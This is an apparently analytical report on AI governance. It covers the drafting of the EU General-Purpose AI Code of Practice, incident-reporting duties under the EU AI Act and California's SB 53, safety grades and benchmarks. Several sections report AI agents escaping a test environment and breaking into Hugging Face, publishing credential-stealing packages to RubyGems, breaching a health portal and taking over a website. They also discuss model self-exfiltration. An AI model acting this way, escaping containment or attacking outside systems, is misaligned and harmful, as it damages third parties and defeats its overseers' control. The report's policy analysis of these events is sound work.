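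The European Commission has also begun to publish something very like a legal commentary. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company must manage systemic risk. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of the clause, then compares the clause with practice in other dangerous industries and provides a checklist. The EU's Publications Office lists the Commission's own technology department as the author, so the interpretation has official backing, whoever drafted it. An academic group could use the same method on other clauses, though without that backing.

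### Auditors

Auditors compare what a company did with a criterion, so they have little to audit without one. Carmakers have ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems in vehicles. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds no comparable standard for the most advanced AI, though it suggests voluntary commitments and policy research may help fill the gap.

Until such a standard exists, auditors can only check a company against its own rules, as under the White House accord. Outside experts could supply better criteria, and the Commission's report on Commitment 8 shows what usable criteria look like. The Code requires a provider to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. An auditor with a checklist can ask who holds each one, what staff and computing power they have, and whether the person assuring the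 board that risks are under control also owns those risks.

Someone must also decide who is qualified to audit AI models. The European Commission's AI Office held a workshop on this and published *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Academics can help here because they can define competence in testing without seeing any company's secrets.

### The EU duty to report serious incidents

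The duty to report serious incidents shows how much can depend on an interpretation. Providers of systemic-risk models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that directly or indirectly lead to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
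- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The attack killed nobody and damaged no machinery. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, published by the Institute for Law & AI in October 2026, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch asked whether OpenAI had to report it.

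On the narrow reading, the answer is no. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and nothing public suggests a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. That leaves harm to property, which here seems to mean physical objects. Legislators wrote the definition for AI systems (products set up for some use) and did not adapt it when they later added rules for the models inside those products.

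Bastians and Herbosch prefer a purposive reading, based on what the duty is for. The duty is meant to let regulators learn of dangers that only companies can see, and a definition that excludes most cyberattacks would defeat that purpose. The Commission's guidelines and the Code both include serious cybersecurity breaches, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists a five-day deadline for reporting them. The guidelines give "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters as an example. Since "self" implies that the model can do the copying, Bastians and Herbosch conclude that a breach can include an attack by a model as well as an attack on one.

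The Act's scope is another obstacle to this reading. The Act applies most clearly to models on the EU market, but the main attacker was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, while the incident was under way. Bastians and Herbosch argue that Sol's indirect involvement was enough to bring the incident within the Act, and that a useful report would then have to cover the internal model too. This argument would not apply to an incident that involved only internal models.

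MLex (2026) describes a related dispute over the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but lawmakers and lawyers disagree about whether it covers a model that escapes a supposedly closed test. The lawyers cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) think the exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope.

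The purposive reading is persuasive about what the duty should achieve. It is a weaker basis for a fine, because the guidelines and the Code are not binding, and a company could reasonably object to being punished under a definition that a regulator had extended. Bastians and Herbosch also recommend covering near misses and some incidents involving only internal models, though they admit that the Act may not support covering the internal incidents. Readers have to separate these proposals from their account of existing law, as they would with a Restatement that mixes the two.

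OpenAI did report the Hugging Face incident, so the dispute matters more for two others. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of code, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords or other credentials. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. It may not have reported the RubyGems incident because it reads the law narrowly, or for another reason, such as doubt about whether the incident was serious enough.

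The Commission has asked questions but has not settled what the rules mean. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, which favours a broad reading, but her remark was not formal guidance. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers only high-risk systems and, as Freshfields notes, does not address the separate duty on general-purpose models. The Commission had not published revised guidance on that duty by late November.

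California's law leaves less room for this kind of argument. Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model are reportable only if they cause death or bodily injury, and nobody could plausibly use the law's purpose to read that condition out of the text. The Institute for Law & AI therefore recommends amending the statute, after a state executive order asked officials to propose a new definition. When a law's text is precise but too narrow, outside experts can't fix it through interpretation and have to persuade legislators to change it.

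### Obstacles, and which could ease with time

Commentators have few decided cases to work from. Courts have no settled product-liability doctrine even for AI tools that invent legal citations, according to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026). It also cites *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which a New York trial court let claims about an algorithm's design proceed past an early motion to dismiss, which doesn't establish that the design was negligent. This shortage should ease as more people sue, but more slowly if companies settle or the Commission resolves disputes through private dialogue, since neither produces a reasoned public decision.

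Secrecy is less likely to fade by itself. OpenAI reported another incident to the Commission after agents identifying themselves as its systems took over DseWiki, a German website for developers. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) says a spokesperson would not disclose when the report arrived. Four outside researchers could still count 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents because the website was public, but outsiders could not do the same for an incident inside a company's own network. Under SB 53, the public gets only an annual summary of incident reports. Lawsuits can force companies to disclose documents, but commentators would benefit more from a rule requiring regulators to publish anonymised reports.

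The law also changes quickly. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, less than two years after it entered into force. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the amending regulation as adding prohibitions and enforcement tools as well as postponing duties. Academic publishing is slower. One article on AI liability cited in *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) is not due to appear until 2027. Bastians and Herbosch show that scholars can publish a detailed legal reading within about three months of an incident if they don't wait for a journal. An online commentary could keep up with a statute, though probably not with company frameworks that change several times a year. It would be more useful if it concentrated on terms that survive amendments, such as "state of the art".

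Scholars also disagree, as they do about escaped test models, and a company can cite whichever one suits it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that proposals for reporting systems had different and even conflicting designs and goals. Courts can eventually settle disputes about what a law means. Until then, a commentary that states both sides fairly can show companies where the risk lies. Disputes about what the law should achieve may last much longer, because some scholars want regulators to hear of every near miss and others worry about overloading 36 officials with reports.

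Early commentary can also go unanswered. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, written before the Act became law, asked how anyone would uniformly apply the threshold for a "serious" incident. More than two years later, the Commission had still not given model providers a full answer.

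## The EU Code of Practice: independent experts as drafters

Thirteen independent experts wrote the EU Code of Practice, whereas commentators interpret rules that others wrote. The Code is therefore the fullest test so far of what outsiders can do as drafters. However, the European Commission's AI Office chose the experts, judged with the member states whether their text was adequate, and now applies it.

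### How the AI Office chose the drafters

The AI Act required the AI Office to encourage and facilitate a code of practice but did not specify who should write it. The Office decided that the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups would be academics and other independent experts who volunteered. Under the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), candidates needed relevant expertise and the ability to run a large drafting exercise. They could have no financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality, and they had to declare any direct or indirect interest related to the Code. The Office said it might publish appointees' declarations.

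The chairs and vice-chairs were unpaid, although from September 2024 the work took part of every week, and sometimes much more. Not paying them removed one possible source of influence but also favoured people whose universities or institutes could spare them.

Three of the four groups produced the safety chapter. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on companies' internal governance.

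The rules covered money more thoroughly than careers or shared ideas. The call did not bar chairs from joining an AI company afterwards. One vice-chair, Markus Anderljung, was the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper whose authors included company staff. Another, Rishi Bommasani, also co-wrote the report that influenced California's SB 53. These links are not financial conflicts, and they probably helped the drafters judge what companies could do. But because Bommasani worked on both the Code and the California report, the two are not fully independent, and their agreement on a point is weaker evidence for it.

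Contractors also supported the chairs. The AI Office expected to use them for tasks such as consolidating comments, and whoever sorts hundreds of comments can affect which ones the chairs notice. In June 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman alleging that the consultancies supporting the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). The consultancies' staff had not gone through the selection process for chairs.

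### Four versions in eight months

More than 430 organisations and individuals answered a consultation before drafting began. Nearly 1,000 participants then joined an opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They included AI companies, firms that build products on their models, authors' and publishers' groups, campaigners and academics.

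In each round, the chairs published a draft, the working groups discussed it online, and participants had a limited period, initially two weeks, to comment in writing. The chairs then combined the comments into the next draft. They also met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament.

The first draft of the Code came out on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) records that the chairs received 354 written submissions in between. The comment period lasted two weeks, which left the chairs about three weeks to finish reading and redraft. Even spread over those three weeks, the submissions would come to about 17 a day, including weekends. A chair with so little time will find a precise amendment from a company's legal department easier to use than a general objection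 from a small charity.

AI companies also had separate workshops with the chairs, the first on 23 October 2024, before the first draft appeared. The AI Office justified these workshops by calling the providers the Code's "main addressees", and promised to make minutes available to all participants.

The third draft was due in mid-February 2025 but appeared on 11 March. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* reports that the chairs wanted it to reflect the comments and be legally robust, and that company executives had criticised the draft rules. The draft had sixteen commitments on safety and security, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), and written comments closed on 30 March. The final version was due by early May but came out on 10 July, three weeks before the Act's duties for these models began to apply. Participants had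 no further published draft to comment on during the last three months, when the drafters settled some of the most disputed wording.

### Three provisions from draft to final text

The safety chapter went from sixteen commitments to ten. Drafters can merge two duties without weakening either, so the individual provisions are a better guide to the chapter's strength than the number of commitments.

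| | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every provider must assess | Six, including large-scale discrimination | Four, with discrimination on an optional list | The same four, plus a compulsory search for others |
| External evaluators | "Sufficient" independent testing before release | External assessment of systemic risk before release, with exceptions | External evaluation of the model before release, with exceptions |
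| Publication | Frameworks and model reports, with sensitive parts removed | Information relevant to public understanding of the risks, where necessary | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce the risks |

The drafters shortened the list of risks and later restored part of it. Besides discrimination, the first draft listed cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, manipulation and the automation of AI research. The third draft kept four of these as compulsory and dropped automated research as a separate risk.

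Both sides of the dispute over discrimination could cite the Act's definition of systemic risk. The definition covers risks specific to "high-impact capabilities", which supports leaving discrimination out, since a weak model can discriminate as easily as a powerful one. But it also mentions harm to fundamental rights, which supports including it. Industry groups argued throughout that the Code should not go beyond the Act. In a March 2025 letter reported by ANSA (2025), members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act replied that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text".

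In the final text, a provider must assess the four named risks and follow a structured process to identify others, including risks to fundamental rights. This provision is weaker than it was in November 2024 but stronger than in March 2025. According to Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights.

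**The duty to use external evaluators** became firmer but narrower. The Act requires providers to evaluate their models without saying that outsiders must take part. According to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, civil society groups wanted compulsory external assessment, while AI companies tended to prefer assessing themselves. The final text is closer to what civil society groups wanted, because it requires external evaluation unless the provider qualifies for one of two exceptions. It also requires providers to give some independent evaluators free access to a model after release to look for problems that earlier tests missed.

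The third draft had outsiders assess systemic risk, but the final text narrows their task to evaluating the model. For instance, an outside laboratory might report that a model can write working malware but have no role in judging the company's argument that its safeguards make the risk acceptable.

The **publication** requirements clearly became weaker. Under the first draft, providers would have published their safety frameworks and their reports on each model, without sensitive details. Under the final text, they publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Civil society groups and academics had wanted more public information. Andrews reports that in July 2025 a cross-party group of lawmakers, including Benifei, complained about last-minute removals of public transparency.

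The AI Office still receives the full documents, but outsiders cannot compare a summary with the evidence behind it. For example, xAI changed its safety framework in June 2026 without publishing an account of the changes. It may have explained them to the AI Office, but the public cannot check.

### The charge of privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued in *Coded for Privileged Access* (April 2025) that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and used them to weaken the Code. They drew on interviews with insiders and an analysis of lobbying papers. According to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, they found that model providers, including fifteen US technology companies, attended dedicated workshops with the chairs. In their own workshops, campaigners, publishers and small firms were mostly limited to upvoting questions and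 comments with emojis on Slido, an online polling platform. The European Writers' Council, which took part in the process, supported the complaint in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025).

Two months later, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) made a more serious allegation, that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, so he may have had good sources, but the article cites no document for this claim. The lawmakers' July letter also said that most providers had "reportedly" received the full final draft, while the Parliament had not been consulted on significant changes. The lawmakers were relying on reports, so their letter may not be separate evidence.

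In April, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded to the campaign groups by denying any "structural favouring" and saying that every participant had an equal chance to contribute through the same channels. The claim about channels is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's call, which had promised providers separate workshops. A better defence is that the Office announced the workshops in advance, arranged for minutes, and needed to hear from the firms that would have to carry out the measures. By March 2025 the chairs were also planning extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on other firms' models. These points don't address the later allegation about exclusive access to the text, because workshop minutes would not show who received a draft by email.

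In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs emphasised the breadth of input, describing contributions from hundreds of participants and three rounds of "insightful and instructive" feedback. They also credited the expertise of providers. Their account shows that they listened to more than one side, but not how much weight they gave each.

Others judged the result a success. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) praised a "transparent, inclusive process" from which other governments could learn, while acknowledging questions about lobbying. Benifei and Michael McNamara, the co-chairs of the Parliament's working group on the AI Act, endorsed the final Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament AI Act working group co-chairs endorsed general-purpose AI code*. They did so even though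 both were among the lawmakers who complained about the late changes.

Industry criticised the Code from the opposite direction. The Computer & Communications Industry Association called the final version overly prescriptive and said it went beyond the Act. Complaints from both sides don't prove that the chairs struck a fair balance, since each side has reason to ask for more than it expects to get.

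### Better information or pressure?

Companies can legitimately influence drafters by giving them information they lack. Suppose the chairs propose that external evaluators finish their work in five days, and a company shows from its records that a proper biological test takes twenty. The chairs should extend the deadline, just as they should if a student had brought them the same records. Pressure, however, depends on who applies it. If a company says it will not sign unless the chairs remove external evaluation, the chairs have learned nothing about whether external evaluation works.

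The Code was open to pressure because it was voluntary. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some in the EU had made signatures from big companies "the currency of the Code's success", so companies could dilute the text by threatening not to sign. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, five months before the text was final. The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code.

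The threat of refusing to sign gave a company leverage mainly to the extent that the Commission wanted the Code to succeed as a voluntary measure. A company that refuses must still obey the Act and show that its alternative methods are adequate. The Commission can also give the Code "general validity" through a further legal act. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* notes that nobody has defined this term, but on one reading it would make the Code's measures binding on every provider, including those that refused to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati urged the Commission to use this power, if necessary with a stricter text.

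The three provisions fit different explanations. External evaluation stayed in the Code although companies had resisted it, which is good evidence that the chairs did not simply write what companies wanted. One of its exceptions, for providers that cannot find a qualified evaluator after searching for one, responds to a practical problem that anyone could check.

The Code's list of risks is mixed evidence of the chairs' independence. They had a respectable legal reason to leave out discrimination, but industry wanted it left out too. Fundamental rights were partly restored after lawmakers protested, so pressure also helped broaden the Code.

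The change to the publication rules is the hardest to explain as a response to better information. Some details of safeguards would help attackers, but the first draft already let companies withhold sensitive material, so that concern does not explain why a company should be allowed to publish only a summary, or nothing if it considers publication unnecessary. It is reasonable to suspect pressure, because the change came late and was not shown in another public draft, though the chairs may have had a legal reason, such as the lack of a clear duty in the Act to publish these documents.

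The drafters could have settled much of this by publishing a reason for each important change and the submissions that prompted it. Chatham House similarly proposed that the AI Office and the Code's architects publish a report on the difficult choices in the design, including how to handle lobbying.

### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Commission warns that new signatures may take time to appear on the list, which might explain part of the difference, but some early signatories have probably left or merged.

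xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code's "over-reach" would throttle the development of advanced models in Europe. Google signed while warning that the Code risked slowing Europe down. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list.

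The chairs won formal support from most leading Western developers for a text that included external evaluation, a substantial achievement for unpaid outsiders. The signatures are weaker evidence that the companies agreed with the text, because signing also made it easier to comply with the law. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less regulatory scrutiny and smaller fines.

### The Signatory Taskforce

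The chairs' formal role ended with the drafting. Much of the discussion about how to apply the Code has since moved to the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. Membership is open to companies that signed the Code, and most of them have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce*. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are members, and the group first met at the end of January 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force*). It discusses guidance, technical developments and research. Nearly 1,000 participants had some chance to comment during the drafting, but those from universities and charities have no seat in the Taskforce.

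The Taskforce's July 2026 meeting shows why membership matters. At that meeting, the AI Office limited marginal-risk clauses to exceptional circumstances. CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* says these clauses deal with cases where a developer wants to proceed because a rival has deployed a potentially unsafe system. The chairs did not write permission to do this into the Code.

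The AI Office's position was stricter than a company hoping to use its clause freely would have wanted, but more lenient than the chairs' text, because a signatory can now argue that its circumstances are exceptional. The AI Office may have been right, since a rule that ignored competitors entirely might be unrealistic. But the decision concerned one of the most important differences between the Code and the companies' own policies, and the discussion was between officials and companies.

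### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its enforcement powers. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than thirty companies received questions about copyright and training data. Another set of requests covered security, monitoring after release and external evaluation, a practice that the chairs made the default.

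OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of formal questions, although both had signed the Code. The AI Office approached them after deciding that the documents they had volunteered about their agents' attacks on other organisations were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

The companies could contest the Commission's authority to ask about models that were still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but will apply them if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This rule is workable, but it came from an unnamed official speaking to the press, and a company could ask the EU's courts to reject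 it.

Independent experts can advise and issue warnings during enforcement, but the Commission decides what to do. They do this partly through the Act's scientific panel, of which Bengio is a member. Punto Informatico reports that the AI Office sent the requests on the panel's advice. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss the incidents and met in person for the first time on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser.

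The actions the Commission had published by early December 2026 were mostly requests for information, a preliminary step. It is too early to say whether the Commission will hold signatories to the Code's wording when a company objects. If it imposes a fine, the Act requires it to take account of commitments the provider made under a code of practice. The chairs' text could therefore affect the size of the fine, even though signing is voluntary.

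### Drafting without control of interpretation

The chairs tried to guide how later readers would interpret the Code. In the safety chapter, as quoted by Andrews, signatories recognise the importance of "purposive interpretation focused on systemic risk assessment and mitigation". If a clause has two plausible meanings, a signatory should prefer the one that better serves safety. This principle supports the broad reading of "serious incident" that Bastians and Herbosch proposed after the attack on Hugging Face. An outside scholar can also use it to criticise the AI Office's position on marginal-risk clauses, by asking how a rival's carelessness makes a dangerous model safer.

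But the instruction about interpretation is itself open to interpretation. A company could say that staying ahead of a careless rival reduces the total risk, and the chairs have no authority to rule that this misreads their text. The chairs had the most influence where they wrote a specific default, such as external evaluation before release, because a company has to justify departing from it. Where the text depends on a judgement, such as whether publication is "necessary", the provider makes that judgement first and the public may never see the evidence for it, so the chairs had the least influence there.

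The Commission has also gone beyond the chairs' list of named risks. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists the systemic risks that providers must address as the Code's four plus "threats to fundamental rights". In this case, official interpretation could make the Code more demanding than its drafters did, so their loss of control over the text does not always favour companies.

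According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office is to review the Code at least every two years, so a review is due by mid-2027. Companies have to sign an updated version afresh and may withdraw, so they could again threaten to refuse. European standards could eventually replace the Code as the main route to compliance, though artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that this won't happen before August 2027. If the Commission gives the work of writing those standards to the bodies behind JTC 21, drafting will move from thirteen experts with no declared financial stake to committees whose members come mostly from industry.

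## Experts without a drafting seat: scores, reports and panels

Few experts ever get to draft a code. Most of those who want to change AI safety norms publish a report, a grade or an open letter and hope that a company or legislature acts on it. It is easy to overrate what they achieve, because companies revise their policies so often that some change will follow almost any publication. A claim of influence should therefore meet three conditions:

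- Someone can name the rule or practice that changed.
- There is a plausible path from the expert work to the change, such as matching wording or a legislator who cites the work.
- There is some reason to think the change would not have happened anyway.

Suppose a professor shows in March that a company's test for biological risk is worthless, and the company drops the test in June. The change is easy to identify, and if the company cites the paper, so is the path from the paper to the change. But if every rival had dropped the same test by May, the company would probably have followed them without the paper. The third condition is the hardest to check because nobody can rerun events. The best available evidence is usually what the company or legislature was planning before the experts spoke, and what else was pushing it in the same direction.

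### The California Report and SB 53

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani and colleagues, has the strongest claim to influence. Governor Gavin Newsom requested it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, the stricter bill that preceded SB 53. He chose Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to lead the work. They published a draft in March 2025, collected comments and released the final version on 17 June.

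The authors wrote in a personal capacity and took no position on any bill. But Li, one of the leaders, had publicly opposed SB 1047, so Newsom knew roughly where she stood. She had also co-founded an AI company, World Labs. The draft's reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who were helping to write the EU Code at the time.

Several of the report's recommendations appear in SB 53, but most of them had also been in the bill Newsom vetoed.

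| Recommendation | SB 53 (2025) | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish information about their safety practices | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting of dangerous incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Outside verification of safety claims | Companies disclose how far third parties took part | Compulsory annual audits |
| Legal protection for outside evaluators | No | No |
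| Thresholds that can change with the technology | A state agency recommends updates each year | A state board could update them |

The report therefore can't be credited with inventing these provisions. Its more plausible effects are that California got a law at all and that the law relied on disclosure. SB 53 omits two of SB 1047's rules, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one.

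The report's influence on the law is unusually easy to trace. When Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, it mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. He added the disclosure and incident-reporting duties in July, about three weeks after the final report. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after his veto, and his office said the law built on the report's recommendations.

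Newsom had refused many of the bill's provisions a year earlier, and the scholars' argument for disclosure helped to separate them from the ones he disliked. I think he also signed partly because the bill was milder, and to that extent the scholars mostly gave him a respectable reason to do what he already wanted.

They had less success with verification, although they called their approach "trust but verify". They recommended legal protection for outside evaluators, who may be sued or have their accounts suspended for probing a company's model without permission, but legislators left this out of SB 53. An interim version would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause before passing the bill.

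### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns against an uncontrolled race to superintelligence, publishes report cards on leading AI companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes how seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories for the July 2026 edition of FLI's AI Safety Index. The reviewers relied largely on published documents, supplemented by a survey FLI sent to each company.

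Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek cautions that the scores aren't certifications of how safely any model performs. Like the Stelling scores for safety frameworks, they depend heavily on what companies have written down.

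In principle, a ranking gives companies a reason to improve. If the six categories count equally, a company that raised its grade in one from a D to a B would gain two points in that category and a third of a point overall. That would have lifted Google DeepMind to 2.34, past OpenAI.

The clearest change linked to the Index is that companies now answer its survey. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced for FLI that five companies took part for the first time in the December 2025 edition. They would not have answered the survey if FLI hadn't sent it, so the third condition is easily met. But a company can answer a survey without changing how it tests or releases models.

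Uneven participation also makes the rankings harder to interpret. Five companies answered again in 2026, this time out of nine instead of eight. Meta, which answered, rose two places, while xAI, which did not, fell three. Some of that movement may reflect what the reviewers were told about each company rather than what it did.

It is much harder to name a safety rule that a company rewrote because of its grade. One candidate is OpenAI's publication of its whistleblowing policy, which FLI credited in the July 2025 edition. But press coverage is the better explanation, because FLI noted that OpenAI published the policy only after journalists exposed restrictive terms in it.

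The weakest category, "existential safety", has not visibly improved either. It covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Fortune (2025) reported that every company received a D or an F for it in December 2025. Seven months later, the reviewers called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate", according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The reviewers also disliked how companies' policies on military work changed. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually abandoned their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026.

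After coming last, Mistral said the Index didn't suit its way of developing models. It has a point, since it lets anyone download many of its models and can't monitor or withdraw copies on other people's computers. But that doesn't explain why it ignored the survey, where it could have described what it does instead. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said the institute had contacted the company "many, many times".

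A company that dislikes its grade can also point out that a campaigning organisation chose the questions. The outside reviewers weaken this objection, but they can only grade the categories they are given.

### Watching for edits

The Midas Project, a small American non-profit, tracks changes to AI companies' published policies and publicises those it considers important. Zhu later measured such changes systematically, but a monitor like the Midas Project can object within days, while the staff who made the edit still remember why they made it.

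In March 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website a set of voluntary commitments it had made with the Biden White House. After the technology site TechCrunch reported the removal, Anthropic said it still stood by the commitments and would add a section to its transparency page showing how its work matched them. This case meets all three conditions. Anthropic promised a specific addition to a named page, it did so in response to questions about the removal, and no law required the addition and no rival was pressing for it. But the change was small and concerned how Anthropic described an old promise.

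The effect of outside scrutiny is less certain in a larger case. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for publishing a final safety framework. The Midas Project drew attention to the lapse, and xAI published a framework in August. But in the meantime xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU Code, which requires signatories to have a framework, so it would probably have needed to write one anyway.

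The Midas Project's most ambitious attempt concerned the meaning of a company's rules. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as reaching its "High" level for cybersecurity. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards at that level against a model that works against its developer's intentions, and said OpenAI had not put them in place.

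OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It read the safeguards as necessary only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, and it did not believe this one could. Under SB 53, this disagreement could decide whether a company had broken the law, but only California's Attorney General could sue for a penalty. The Midas Project could make OpenAI explain its reading in public but could not force it to accept another.

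OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. By then its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which would have been enough reason for the rewrite, so the critics may not have prompted it.

Groups that monitor AI companies can be drawn into legal disputes with them. In 2025, during its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project and several other critics for information about their funding. It wanted to know whether Musk was behind them, which the Midas Project denied. A large company can handle such a dispute more easily than a non-profit with a handful of staff.

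### Safety benchmarks

Researchers can also influence practice by building the tests that companies use. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a method for scoring a model's answers, for example by how often they contain hateful text. If companies adopted one, the researchers who built it would have a say in what counts as safe without anyone amending a policy.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of these benchmarks about what happens to the benchmarks once they are built. The interviews lasted about an hour each and took place between November 2025 and January 2026. The developers often didn't know whether anyone used their benchmarks. One had put his online, presented it at a conference and talked to people in the field, but still couldn't tell whether any company had adopted it.

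The participants who worked in industry relied on internal tests, user feedback, usage records and adversarial testing for their own safety evaluations, rather than published benchmarks. One participant suspected that companies develop and publicise safety benchmarks partly for public relations.

The interviews suggest several reasons for the gap. Public prompts can end up in the training data for new models, which then answer those prompts well without becoming safer in general. One developer therefore estimates an expiry date for each dataset he publishes. A benchmark also stops distinguishing between models once they all score near the top.

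Harm is hard to score. A participant who worked on mental health had to run repeated training sessions and rounds of scoring because even psychiatrists struggled to agree on which answers were harmful. Another participant thought such disagreement was often legitimate, since a stereotype that offends people in one country may mean little in another. She thought a benchmark should record the range of views. A company using her benchmark would then have to decide whose view of harm to apply.

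Only one of the five developers regularly updated his benchmark. Another had planned to but lost the incentive when he didn't hear whether people were using it. A benchmark without users can go out of date, which then gives companies a good reason not to use it. Li and colleagues propose that a body such as NIST find out which benchmarks companies use and tell the developers.

The study interviewed five people, recruited mostly through the researchers' own contacts and social media, so it can't show how common any of this is. Four of the five worked in industry when interviewed, and their benchmarks covered subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health. Tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons may fare differently, because company frameworks set thresholds for that risk.

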